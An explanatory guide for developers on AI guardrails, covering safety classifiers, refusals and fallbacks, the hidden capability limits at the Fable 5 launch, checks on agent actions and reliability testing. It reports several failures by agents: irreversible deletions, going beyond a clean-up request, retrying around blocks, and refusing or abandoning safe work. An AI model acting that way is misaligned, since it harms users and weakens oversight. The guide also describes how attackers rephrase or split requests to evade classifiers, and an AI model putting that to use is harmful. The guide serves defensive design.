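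Even a small amount of added text can change a verdict. Many products search a collection of documents and attach the results to the user's question, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful questions, first with each question alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages added. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the models judged replies, adding the passages to the question changed 8.4% of verdicts even though the reply stayed the same.

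With harmless questions from over-refusal tests, about 14% of verdicts changed, but two-thirds of these changes corrected a false positive. The extra text therefore seems to push the guard models towards "safe", whatever the question. A single document caused most of the effect, perhaps because one passage is already much longer than a typical question. Telling the models to ignore the documents slightly reduced the number of changes, but for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors.

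Long inputs can also cause false positives, depending on how the classifier combines evidence. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on inputs that were mostly code and averaged over 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks because the harmful part was so small. Probes that took the highest score anywhere in the text caught nearly every attack, but one of them flagged 82% of the harmless inputs, since a long text has more places where a high score can occur by chance. A probe that averaged over short stretches and then took the highest average missed 3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless inputs. Training on long inputs gave similar results at 22 times the training cost.

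Developers who can't retrain a classifier can split the input into short pieces and flag it if any piece is flagged. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this raised average performance by about 22 points across six guard models, though two strong ones gained little or nothing. Splitting uses more computing power and can multiply false positives. If a 32,768-word input becomes 64 pieces and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the whole input has about a 6% chance of being falsely flagged. Splitting can also hide a request that an attacker has spread across several pieces.

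Leaving the system prompt and retrieved documents out of a classifier's input keeps the input short, but the classifier then can't detect harm in them. Anthropic's checks on Fable cover everything the model receives, including memory, files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block. A developer can run one check on the user's message and another on the full input, and set a threshold for each using the same harmful and harmless requests at the lengths that occur in the product.

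## Choosing what happens when a safeguard is triggered

When a classifier flags a request, the developer has to decide what the user gets instead of the normal answer. This choice determines how much a false positive harms an honest user and how much an attacker can learn about the classifier.

Suppose a student on a computer security course asks how to get past the login page of a practice website, and a classifier flags the request. The product could respond in four ways:

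| Response | What the student receives |
|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | A statement that the product can't help because the request could enable a cyberattack |
| Partial answer | A general explanation of why login pages fail, without steps for this one |
| Visible fallback | An answer from a less capable model, with a notice of the switch |
| Unannounced limit | An answer that looks normal but is deliberately worse |

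### Refusing with a reason

When a refusal includes a reason, the student learns that a safeguard caused the problem. They can then rephrase the request, look elsewhere or report the mistake.

A refusal gives an attacker nothing to use directly, but it shows which attempts failed. If each disguised version of a harmful request has an independent 5% chance of passing the classifier, an attacker who tries 50 versions has a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A broad reason for the refusal, such as "cybersecurity", reveals less than one that identifies the suspicious phrase.

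Software can easily miss a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that the API returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response, with the same status code as an ordinary answer. The only reliable sign is a field giving "refusal" as the reason the output stopped. The reply may be empty, so a harness that checks only for errors could show the user a blank message, and monitoring based on error rates would miss the refusal. The response usually, but not always, includes a category for the refusal, so the harness shouldn't depend on it. If the classifier stops a reply partway through, the harness should discard the unfinished text.

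The main model can also decline in its own words. Anthropic's streaming documentation describes these refusals as standard text responses, but its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes them as having the same "refusal" stop reason as classifier blocks. Developers should check the stop reason and also read a sample of ordinary replies, so that they can catch these refusals in either case.

### Partial answers and how users rate them

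A partial answer gives general information but leaves out the details that would make it dangerous. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reactions to partial answers and other kinds of refusal.

The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant used four simulated chatbots, one each for offensive language, dangerous or sensitive subjects, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, participants saw two prepared questions and were asked to imagine a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. A request for classic jokes, for example, could come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to use the jokes to offend a particular group.

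One question in each pair received a full answer, and the other received one of four kinds of refusal:

- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a redirection, which declined the request but offered related information;
- *partial compliance*, which gave general information without openly refusing.

GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Each participant rated eight replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. In total, the study collected ratings of 3,840 question-and-reply pairs.

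Participants liked full answers best, whichever motive they had been given. Among the refusals, partial compliance lowered positive ratings the least, by less than half as much as a flat refusal. Explanations and redirections fell between the two, with explanations rated slightly higher, especially on transparency.

The imagined motive had almost no effect on ratings by itself. The best predictor was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations. However, participants rated that match and their satisfaction immediately after the same reply, so a strong link is unsurprising. Refusals lowered ratings more when participants imagined a malicious motive. A developer who adjusts safeguards to maximise user satisfaction could therefore weaken them for the requests they are meant to stop.

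The study's definition of partial compliance makes the result hard to apply. Partially compliant replies had to seem cooperative while being "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that the model was holding anything back. Participants never had to use the information, so they were unlikely to notice what was missing. The security student might be happy with a vague answer at first, but much less so after trying for an hour to make it work.

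A more honest form of partial compliance would state what it omits, such as "I've explained the general weakness but left out the steps for using it." Zheng, Hu and colleagues didn't test this. The closest response they tested was redirection, which openly declined the request and scored lower than partial compliance. Some of partial compliance's advantage may therefore have come from hiding the refusal, and a labelled partial answer could lose that part of the advantage.

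The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only single exchanges with prewritten replies, couldn't confirm that participants kept to their assigned motives, and recruited only in the United States. They screened every reply to make sure it was harmless, so the study provides no evidence on how well partial answers prevent misuse. An attacker might be able to combine several partial answers into a dangerous one.

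Partial answers also create work for the developer. The harness has to send the flagged request back to a model with instructions on what to leave out. Unless the developer has the model add a marker to partial answers, the software can't distinguish them from other replies, so it can't count them or offer an alternative.

The model may also need explicit instructions to comply partially. When Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partial compliance was less common than the other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it last. Current models may behave differently, so developers should check how their own model responds.

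### Falling back to a less capable model

A visible fallback usually gives the user a complete answer and a notice that a different model wrote it. On its help page about Fable models, Anthropic explains that its apps label the reply with the fallback model's name and stay on that model for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back, but the original request stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a less capable model.

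Falling back to a weaker model improves safety only when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers send those requests to Opus 4.8. If a request would be dangerous for either model to answer, the product should refuse it. The fallback notice also gives attackers the same kind of feedback as a refusal.

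One flag can affect many replies. If the classifier flags the third message in a 20-message conversation and the user never switches back, the weaker model writes 18 of the 20 replies. Similarly, if a developer has turned on fallbacks, the API usually sends later requests in a flagged conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so the developer doesn't pay for repeated refusals.

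Developers who use the API have to turn on fallbacks themselves. According to Anthropic, they can let the company choose the fallback model for each category or list up to three models themselves. Anthropic's choices can change, so a developer who has tested the product with a particular fallback model should name it. The fallback receives the same system prompt and tools as the main model but may handle them differently, so it needs testing too.

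Several gaps can turn a fallback back into a refusal:

- **Busy fallback models.** If the fallback model has reached its usage limit, the API returns the original refusal. The developer needs enough capacity for the expected number of flags.
- **Subagents.** The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so each subagent needs its own.
- **Batch jobs.** The API marks refused items as "succeeded" and can't retry them automatically on another model.

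Anthropic recommends logging every refusal and every fallback answer, and setting an alert for when the two counts differ. The harness should also record which model wrote each reply. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute's evaluation software does this. Without such a record, a test of the main model may partly measure the fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this problem in Fable 5's benchmark scores.

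### Limiting answers without notice: the Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with both visible and hidden safeguards. Its launch announcement described classifiers for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (here, extracting the model's abilities to train a competing one). Flagged requests, which occurred in under 5% of sessions, went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Some flagged requests were harmless. For example, the day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was moved to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*).

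The announcement left out a fourth category, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out. It appeared only in the 319-page system card and covered requests about building frontier language models, such as work on the systems that train them. For these requests, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original text, which listed three possible methods:

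- changing the prompt that the model receives;
- using *steering vectors*, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction;
- using *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which is light retraining of a small number of the model's internal values.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction itself. It was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build similarly risky systems without comparable safeguards. It also wanted to stop the people most willing to break its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

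Anthropic forecast in the original system card that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Goldman's Fortune article, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), also gives 0.03%. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) gives 0.05% but cites Fortune, so that figure is almost certainly a mistake.

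Objections began within hours. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". The software developer Ready (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that ordinary companies now train small models, for example to rank search results, and that Anthropic had drawn no clear line between that work and frontier development. A developer who received bad advice couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was impossible or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

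Anthropic reversed the policy by the end of 10 June and apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about frontier model development would go to Opus 4.8, with the switch visible to users, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The next day it suspended all access to Fable 5 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It later restored access. The hidden safeguards had therefore been in use for about three days at most, and Anthropic has published no measurements of their error rate.

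### The arguments for and against hidden limits

Anthropic defended hidden safeguards by saying they can be narrower. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take time to develop because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target hidden ones more precisely and release them quickly "with very few false positives".

The reasoning is plausible because an attacker who sees a notice after every flag can keep rewriting a request until the notice disappears. To catch the rewritten versions, the developer has to block more requests, including more harmless ones. With a hidden limit, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slower and less certain. Anthropic warned that the change could bring more false positives. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one user described being moved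 to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The user said the work was still good and that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice.

That comment also shows why hidden limits are a problem. Users can't reliably tell from reading an answer whether it was restricted. The software calling the model can't detect the restriction or know to retry, because it receives an ordinary response instead of a refusal. An honest developer may spend days fixing a fault that the safeguard introduced, and has no reason to report a false positive.

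As with false flags on biologists, a low overall rate could still mean that a few organisations had many of their requests limited. If the organisations in Anthropic's estimate sent 0.1% of all traffic and accounted for all the limited requests, the safeguard would have limited 30% of their requests (0.03% divided by 0.1%). These organisations may have been heavier users than average, which would lower that share.

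Suppose that 5% of unrestricted answers are poor and that every restricted answer is poor. The safeguard would then cause about 0.6% of poor answers across all traffic, but about 90% of those in the affected organisations. A developer who gets a poor answer doesn't know which figure applies.

Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits narrow but argues that the secrecy did more harm than the extra false positives would have. He considers it worse for people to suspect sabotage in 3% of their requests than for Anthropic to openly move 0.3% of requests to a weaker model, even though 0.3% is ten times the share Anthropic planned to limit. Both percentages are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much the policy reduced trust. Still, a visible fallback can cause less damage even if it is wrong more often, because the user knows about the error and still gets an answer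 from a capable model.

Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Users can see when a visible safeguard applies, but whether the restriction is justified depends on how much the stronger model would help a dangerous developer and how much legitimate research the restriction would block. Anthropic was uncertain how severe the risk was.

### The current rules for Fable models

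Anthropic has since changed which model answers some of the flagged requests. The help page now gives the same rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2:

| Flagged request | What happens in Anthropic's apps | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Biology and chemistry with both helpful and harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Certain work on frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
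| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers | Yes |

The biology category is narrower than at launch because Anthropic retrained its classifier in August. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It charges only in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, but an honest user who triggers a safeguard in one of them still pays for the flagged request, and pays extra if another model answers it.

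Developers can accidentally trigger the block on extracting reasoning. Many prompts ask a model to write out its thinking before it answers or to fill in a "reasoning" field in its output. Anthropic lists both as common causes of this refusal and warns that the wording can also be in a tool description or an optional instruction file. This category has no recommended fallback, so the developer has to change the prompt, for example to ask for a short explanation of the answer or the evidence behind it. If the wording is in the system prompt, every request includes it, so users could get refusals even when their own messages are harmless.

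## Placing checks on an agent's actions

A chat user can rephrase a question that was refused by mistake, but an agent may work through dozens of steps with nobody watching. One wrong block can spoil every step that depends on it. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. The harm depends on what the agent does next. It may give up, as some coding agents did when they misread the malware reminder. It may also repeat the blocked action or try another route, which may be safer or more dangerous than the first.

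Agents need checks because they can do damage while trying to help. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions in long runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Many occurred late in a run, when the agent deleted files or freed other resources to keep going.

Suppose a researcher tells an agent, "My disk is full. Clean up this project." The project contains temporary files that a program can recreate, some old logs, and a folder named "old" with the only copy of last year's measurements. The agent proposes to delete every file nobody has opened for six months, including the measurements. To prevent this loss, the harness could apply fixed rules, ask another model to judge the deletion, or return advice so the agent can change its plan.

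### Fixed rules enforced in code

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The program looks up the relevant facts itself, so an agent can't get approval by asserting that the user has agreed. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- at least one rule permits the call;
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it;
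- no prohibition applies;
- none of the facts that the rules need is missing or malformed.

For the clean-up, the rules could allow deletions inside the project, require the researcher to confirm the exact list of files, and forbid deleting any file that has no backup. If the program can't read the backup records, it blocks the deletion.

Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and proved that the program applies them exactly as written. The proof doesn't protect against a badly chosen rule or an action that bypasses the program. An agent with a general command line could try to delete files through a script whose effects the program can't predict. LeanGuard blocks such commands, but a developer could avoid the problem by giving the agent a delete tool that accepts only a list of files.

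Many requirements are precise enough to enforce in code. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 requirements for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that *symbolic guardrails*, their term for fixed rules in code, could enforce 74% of them. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The requirements that symbolic guardrails could not enforce concerned things like tone, invented facts, or whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

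Hong and colleagues then ran agents with the rules only in the prompt and with many of them also in code. With the prompt alone, between 20% and 78% of tasks included a violation that code could have prevented, depending on the model and the tasks. The code prevented all of these violations by design, and the agents completed more tasks:

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success with rules in the prompt | Success with rules also in code |
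|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline tasks | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| 50 airline tasks | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| 100 in-car tasks | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| 300 medical-records tasks | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

Only the in-car and medical gains were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped by identifying the requirement the agent had violated and giving it a chance to find an allowed alternative. Without the block, the agent would have finished with the wrong result.

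Fixed rules can still be too strict. In one set of tests, Sankar and colleagues let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the harmless tasks required no changes, success on them stayed the same. A read-only rule would save the researcher's measurements but leave the disk full.

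### A model that judges each action

A fixed rule can't easily determine whether "clean up this project" allows an agent to delete a folder of old measurements. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that uses a model to decide such questions. Fixed rules first approve low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project. The model, a classifier, then evaluates the rest, including shell commands, which a coding agent would normally use to delete files.

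The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the tool results, which could contain hostile instructions. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them.

On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the second stage reduced false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, it raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%, though the sample is too small to give a precise miss rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as having the user's consent. It is prone to this mistake with clean-up requests. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate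 lines of work on a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

People can also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline is still a good reason to ask for human approval only when it matters.

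A model judge helped much less in *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), which used 45 computer tasks with harmless requests, each with something nearby that the agent had to preserve. In one, the agent had to clear the user's YouTube history without deleting the rest of the browsing history. An unguarded agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every task, but only 62.2% of them safely. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked each action, safe success stayed at 62.2% and unsafe completion fell from 37.8% to 33.3%. The check turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded safely without it.

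The unguarded agent did worst on tasks where it could wrongly delete or overwrite something. The judge assessed 80% of actions correctly in a broader test, but only half of those from these tasks. The danger depended on details of the computer's state that the agent had often missed too. A judge in the clean-up example therefore needs to know which files have backups. Anthropic now tells its classifier whether a project has unsaved changes before it judges a command that could discard them.

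A judge may also block an agent from deleting temporary files simply because deletion can be dangerous. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed 307 false positives from its own guard model and found that 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Such mistakes reduce the work an agent completes. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that act in physical settings. The agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guardrail, 59.2% with the least disruptive guardrail, and 45.2% with one that had a false positive rate of 26.8%.

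### Predicting the consequences of an action

Some checks ask a model to predict what an action will lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach with four agent models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 for the office work, without predictions and with a check that could block an action based on its predicted outcome.

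| Agent's model | Safety, without and with the check | Completion, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM. The check used 6.3 times as many tokens on the office tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Letting agents consult the predictions without enforcing them had little consistent benefit.

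Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score on the office tasks rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. A check can therefore raise the safety score without recognising danger. To test whether a check does recognise danger, developers can compare it with one that blocks the same share of actions at random.

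### Advice that lets the agent revise its plan

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a check that reads an agent's plan before each action. It returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse", with a written explanation. After an "update", the agent revises its plan and the check reads it again. In the clean-up, the advice might be to keep the "old" folder because it has no backup, delete the temporary files, and ask the researcher about the logs.

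Sun and colleagues paired 51 harmless tasks with 40 hostile instructions and tested four agent models. When the hostile instructions appeared in tool results, the unguarded agents carried them out in 69% of cases and completed the user's task in 42%. With the TRIAD guardrail, these figures were 8% and 73%. About 93% of update requests needed only one revision, but every check takes extra time.

The quality of the advice mattered as much as the chance to revise. Sun and colleagues trained TRIAD's checking model on examples of plans that needed changing. When they used the same model without this training, the agents carried out 5% of the hostile instructions but completed 27% of the users' tasks, because they refused more than half the time. The untrained model tended to treat a partly unsafe plan as entirely unsafe.

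Advice can also come before the agent acts. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what to avoid, what to do instead, and any exceptions. Their system, AgentGuard, loads the rules relevant to the current work into the agent's prompt. It doesn't block actions, so the agent can still ignore the rules.

The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, running each three times with the rules and three times without. Every task included one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The rules reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69% to 27% and raised the share that fully succeeded from 22% to 35%.

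Human reviewers found 129 safety gains in the 300 runs with the rules, but harmless work was lost in 55 runs, including 29 of those with a safety gain. In 19% of the runs with the rules, the agent refused or abandoned work it could have done safely, which never happened without the rules. The reviewers could tell which runs used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements.

### Recovering after a blocked action

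An agent that is told only "denied" has to guess what to change. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeated blocked calls, or tried other forbidden ones, until they ran out of attempts. In one flight-booking task, a rule-based check blocked a request for business class in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative. Five runs ended with no flight booked. MENTOR instead suggests an exact call that the rules allow.

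Sankar and colleagues tested whether explaining why an action was blocked helps agents, using five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. Without the check, the models completed 72.7% of tasks but made at least 33 forbidden calls. With a check that denied forbidden calls without explanation, none went through, and the models completed 68.9% of tasks. When the denial also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without the check. Agents recovered from 48 blocked actions with the explanation, compared with 34 without it. The explanation helped four of the five models, but the largest did worse with it than with a bare denial. Each task ran only once per condition, so the largest model's result may be due to chance.

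The harness also needs a limit on retries, because an agent may keep searching for a way around the block.

| Check | What the agent receives | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OSGuard | A short reason | The task ends after two failed retries |
| TRIAD | An explanation and a suggested change | The task ends after three attempts |
| Claude Code auto mode | The reason and an instruction to find a safer path | A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total; if nobody is available, the process ends |

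*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes another option, which is to block the disputed call after the last retry and send a person the full history. Whichever limit the developer chooses, the agent should be free to finish work that doesn't depend on the blocked action, because many of AgentGuard's losses came from agents that stopped too early.

Which model makes the correction also matters. In *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026), a separate, safety-tuned model rewrote 426 written answers that had scored poorly on a responsible-AI test. Average usefulness fell 22.3%, from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5. When the original model revised its own answers using the same kind of feedback, usefulness was 4.78. However, the separate model brought 97% of answers up to the required standard, compared with 60% for the original model.

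Verma and colleagues found no drop in task completion when they checked agents' actions. They tested four models on 400 tool-use scenarios under four conditions, giving 1,600 runs per condition. Checking each action and letting the agent revise its plan reduced unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.1%, while task completion was 70.2% without the check and 71.3% with it. However, agents revised their plans only 31 times in the 1,600 runs with this check. A check that intervenes so rarely can't change overall completion much, so the result doesn't show that blocking actions is harmless in long tasks.

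### Why the results differ and what each design suits

The experiments measured different things, so the designs can't be ranked by their percentages. AgentGuard had a lot of room to improve safety, because every task contained a trap and the unguarded agent misbehaved in 69% of runs. RAIL Guard had less room, starting from 10.6%. Hong and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that their code enforced, so the count was guaranteed to be zero. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan checked the final state of the computer, so blocking an action counted only if it improved the outcome.

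Fixed rules suit actions whose conditions a program can check, especially irreversible ones. A model judge suits requests that depend on context, provided it can see the relevant facts. Advice is most useful when part of a plan is sound and the agent can still change the rest. A product can combine all three, and for the clean-up agent the developer could set up the checks as follows:

1. **Temporary files.** A fixed rule allows the agent to delete files that the project's own software can recreate.
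2. **Files without a backup.** A fixed rule blocks their deletion unless the researcher confirms the exact list.
3. **Everything else.** A model judges whether the request covers the files, using the researcher's message and the backup records.
4. **After a block.** The harness names the affected files, suggests keeping them or asking about them, and lets the agent continue with the others.

With these checks, the agent can delete the temporary files immediately and ask the researcher one question about the measurements. If the delete tool moves files to a folder on another disk instead of erasing them, the researcher can also undo a mistake that all the checks missed.

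## Measuring the reliability of the complete system

A developer can test the system prompt, the classifiers and the checks on an agent's actions one at a time, but users get them all at once. The layers also affect each other. A longer system prompt can make a classifier miss harmful text, for example, and one blocked step can spoil an agent's whole task. A test of the complete system therefore needs these steps:

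1. Send each request through the finished product, with its prompt, tools, reminders, classifiers and fallback in place.
2. Take requests from real use, and add more on subjects where false positives are likely.
3. Run each request several times.
4. Repeat each request in different words.
5. Count refusals of harmless requests separately from wrong answers.

Tests have to run each task to the end, because a model can refuse partway through. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes tests on biological data analysis. On most of the company's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. A test that sent only the opening question would have missed these refusals.

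The measured refusal rate depends strongly on the requests used to measure it. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks with Claude Fable 5, mostly on science questions, while Anthropic reported them in under 5% of sessions. Neither figure predicts the rate for a particular product. A recipe app would probably have far fewer fallbacks, and a toxicology tool far more.

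A random sample may contain too few sensitive requests. If 1% of a product's requests concern security, a sample of 1,000 has only about ten. The developer can instead test 200 security requests and give their results a weight of 1% in the overall rate. If the product refuses 20% of security requests and 0.5% of all others, its overall refusal rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or about 0.7%.

Test requests should also resemble those from real customers. Snorkel AI (2026), a benchmark developer, found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, such as mentions of hidden tests, in three times as many software-engineering trials with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.8. An automated reviewer counted these signs, and they do not prove that the model behaved differently. But they make it riskier to assume that behaviour in an obvious test will carry over to real use.

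A single success rate can hide an important difference. Here are invented results for two versions of the shop's assistant on the same 1,000 harmless requests:

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 920 | 920 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 20 |
| Refusal | 20 | 60 |

Both versions succeed 92% of the time. Version B is probably better if the harness passes refused requests to staff, because version A would give 60 customers false information. If nobody handles the refusals, the choice is harder. The developer should also record whether the main model or a classifier caused each refusal.

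### Reliability across different wordings

Repeated runs of one request show how much the output varies by chance. Customers also ask for the same thing in different ways, and Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, introduced a measure called *reliable@k* for this. Each test case has *k* related prompts:

reliable@*k* = 1 if the model passes all *k* prompts; otherwise 0

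The benchmark score is the average over all cases. The researchers made the related prompts by rewording the original, adding a compatible requirement, or changing the task or a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

The shop could test its assistant with four prompts per case:

| Request | Original | Reworded | Extra requirement | Changed detail | reliable@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
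| Return an unwanted kettle | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Replace a faulty toaster | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0 |
| Change a delivery address | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Claim for a ruined worktop | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0 |

The assistant passes every original prompt and 13 of the 16 prompts overall (81%), but its reliable@4 is only 50%. Changing a detail can change the correct answer. If the customer bought the unwanted kettle six weeks ago instead of three, the assistant must decline the return to pass.

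Dong and colleagues built their benchmark, IFEval++, by adding nine related prompts to each of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. They tested 46 models, set to always pick the most likely next token, so most of the variation came from the prompts rather than chance. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was 78.4%. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%. The rankings also differed, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th among the open models on the original prompts but seventh on reliable@10.

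If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten versions of a case only 66% of the time. Its actual score was higher because its failures were concentrated in certain cases. For example, it passed 88.8% of the prompts that required JSON, but it passed all ten versions in only 52.9% of those cases. Moving the JSON into code, as in the shop example, would fix these failures.

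Rewording the prompt is too easy a test on its own. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases. When the three other prompts had an extra requirement instead, it passed all four in only 86.5%. The benchmark measures only whether a reply meets its formal requirements, so a badly written answer can pass. A developer who applies the method to a product should also grade the content.

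The harness can change the result considerably. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the open models when each had one attempt, but the small model Qwen3-4B beat it when a program could choose a passing reply from three attempts.

### Default prompts and predictable output

A system prompt can affect reliability even when it has nothing to do with the task. Dong and colleagues compared the provider's default prompt with three personas, a prompt describing a Python programmer, and one encouraging the model to follow instructions. The default tended to give the best results. Some personas lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and the encouraging prompt did not help. One persona clearly made Qwen3-8B less reliable but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

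For some models, including Qwen3, the default is no system prompt. The result is a good reason to test a persona by removing it and running the same requests again, but not a reason for the shop to leave out its returns policy, which the model can't otherwise know. A provider's default is a sensible starting point, perhaps because the provider trained or tuned the model under similar conditions, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

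A fixed system prompt can also make output length more predictable. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 coding prompts, eight times each with a fixed system prompt and eight times without. The system prompt usually shortened the output and often reduced the variance of its length. Predictable lengths make it easier to plan computing capacity and avoid cut-off replies.

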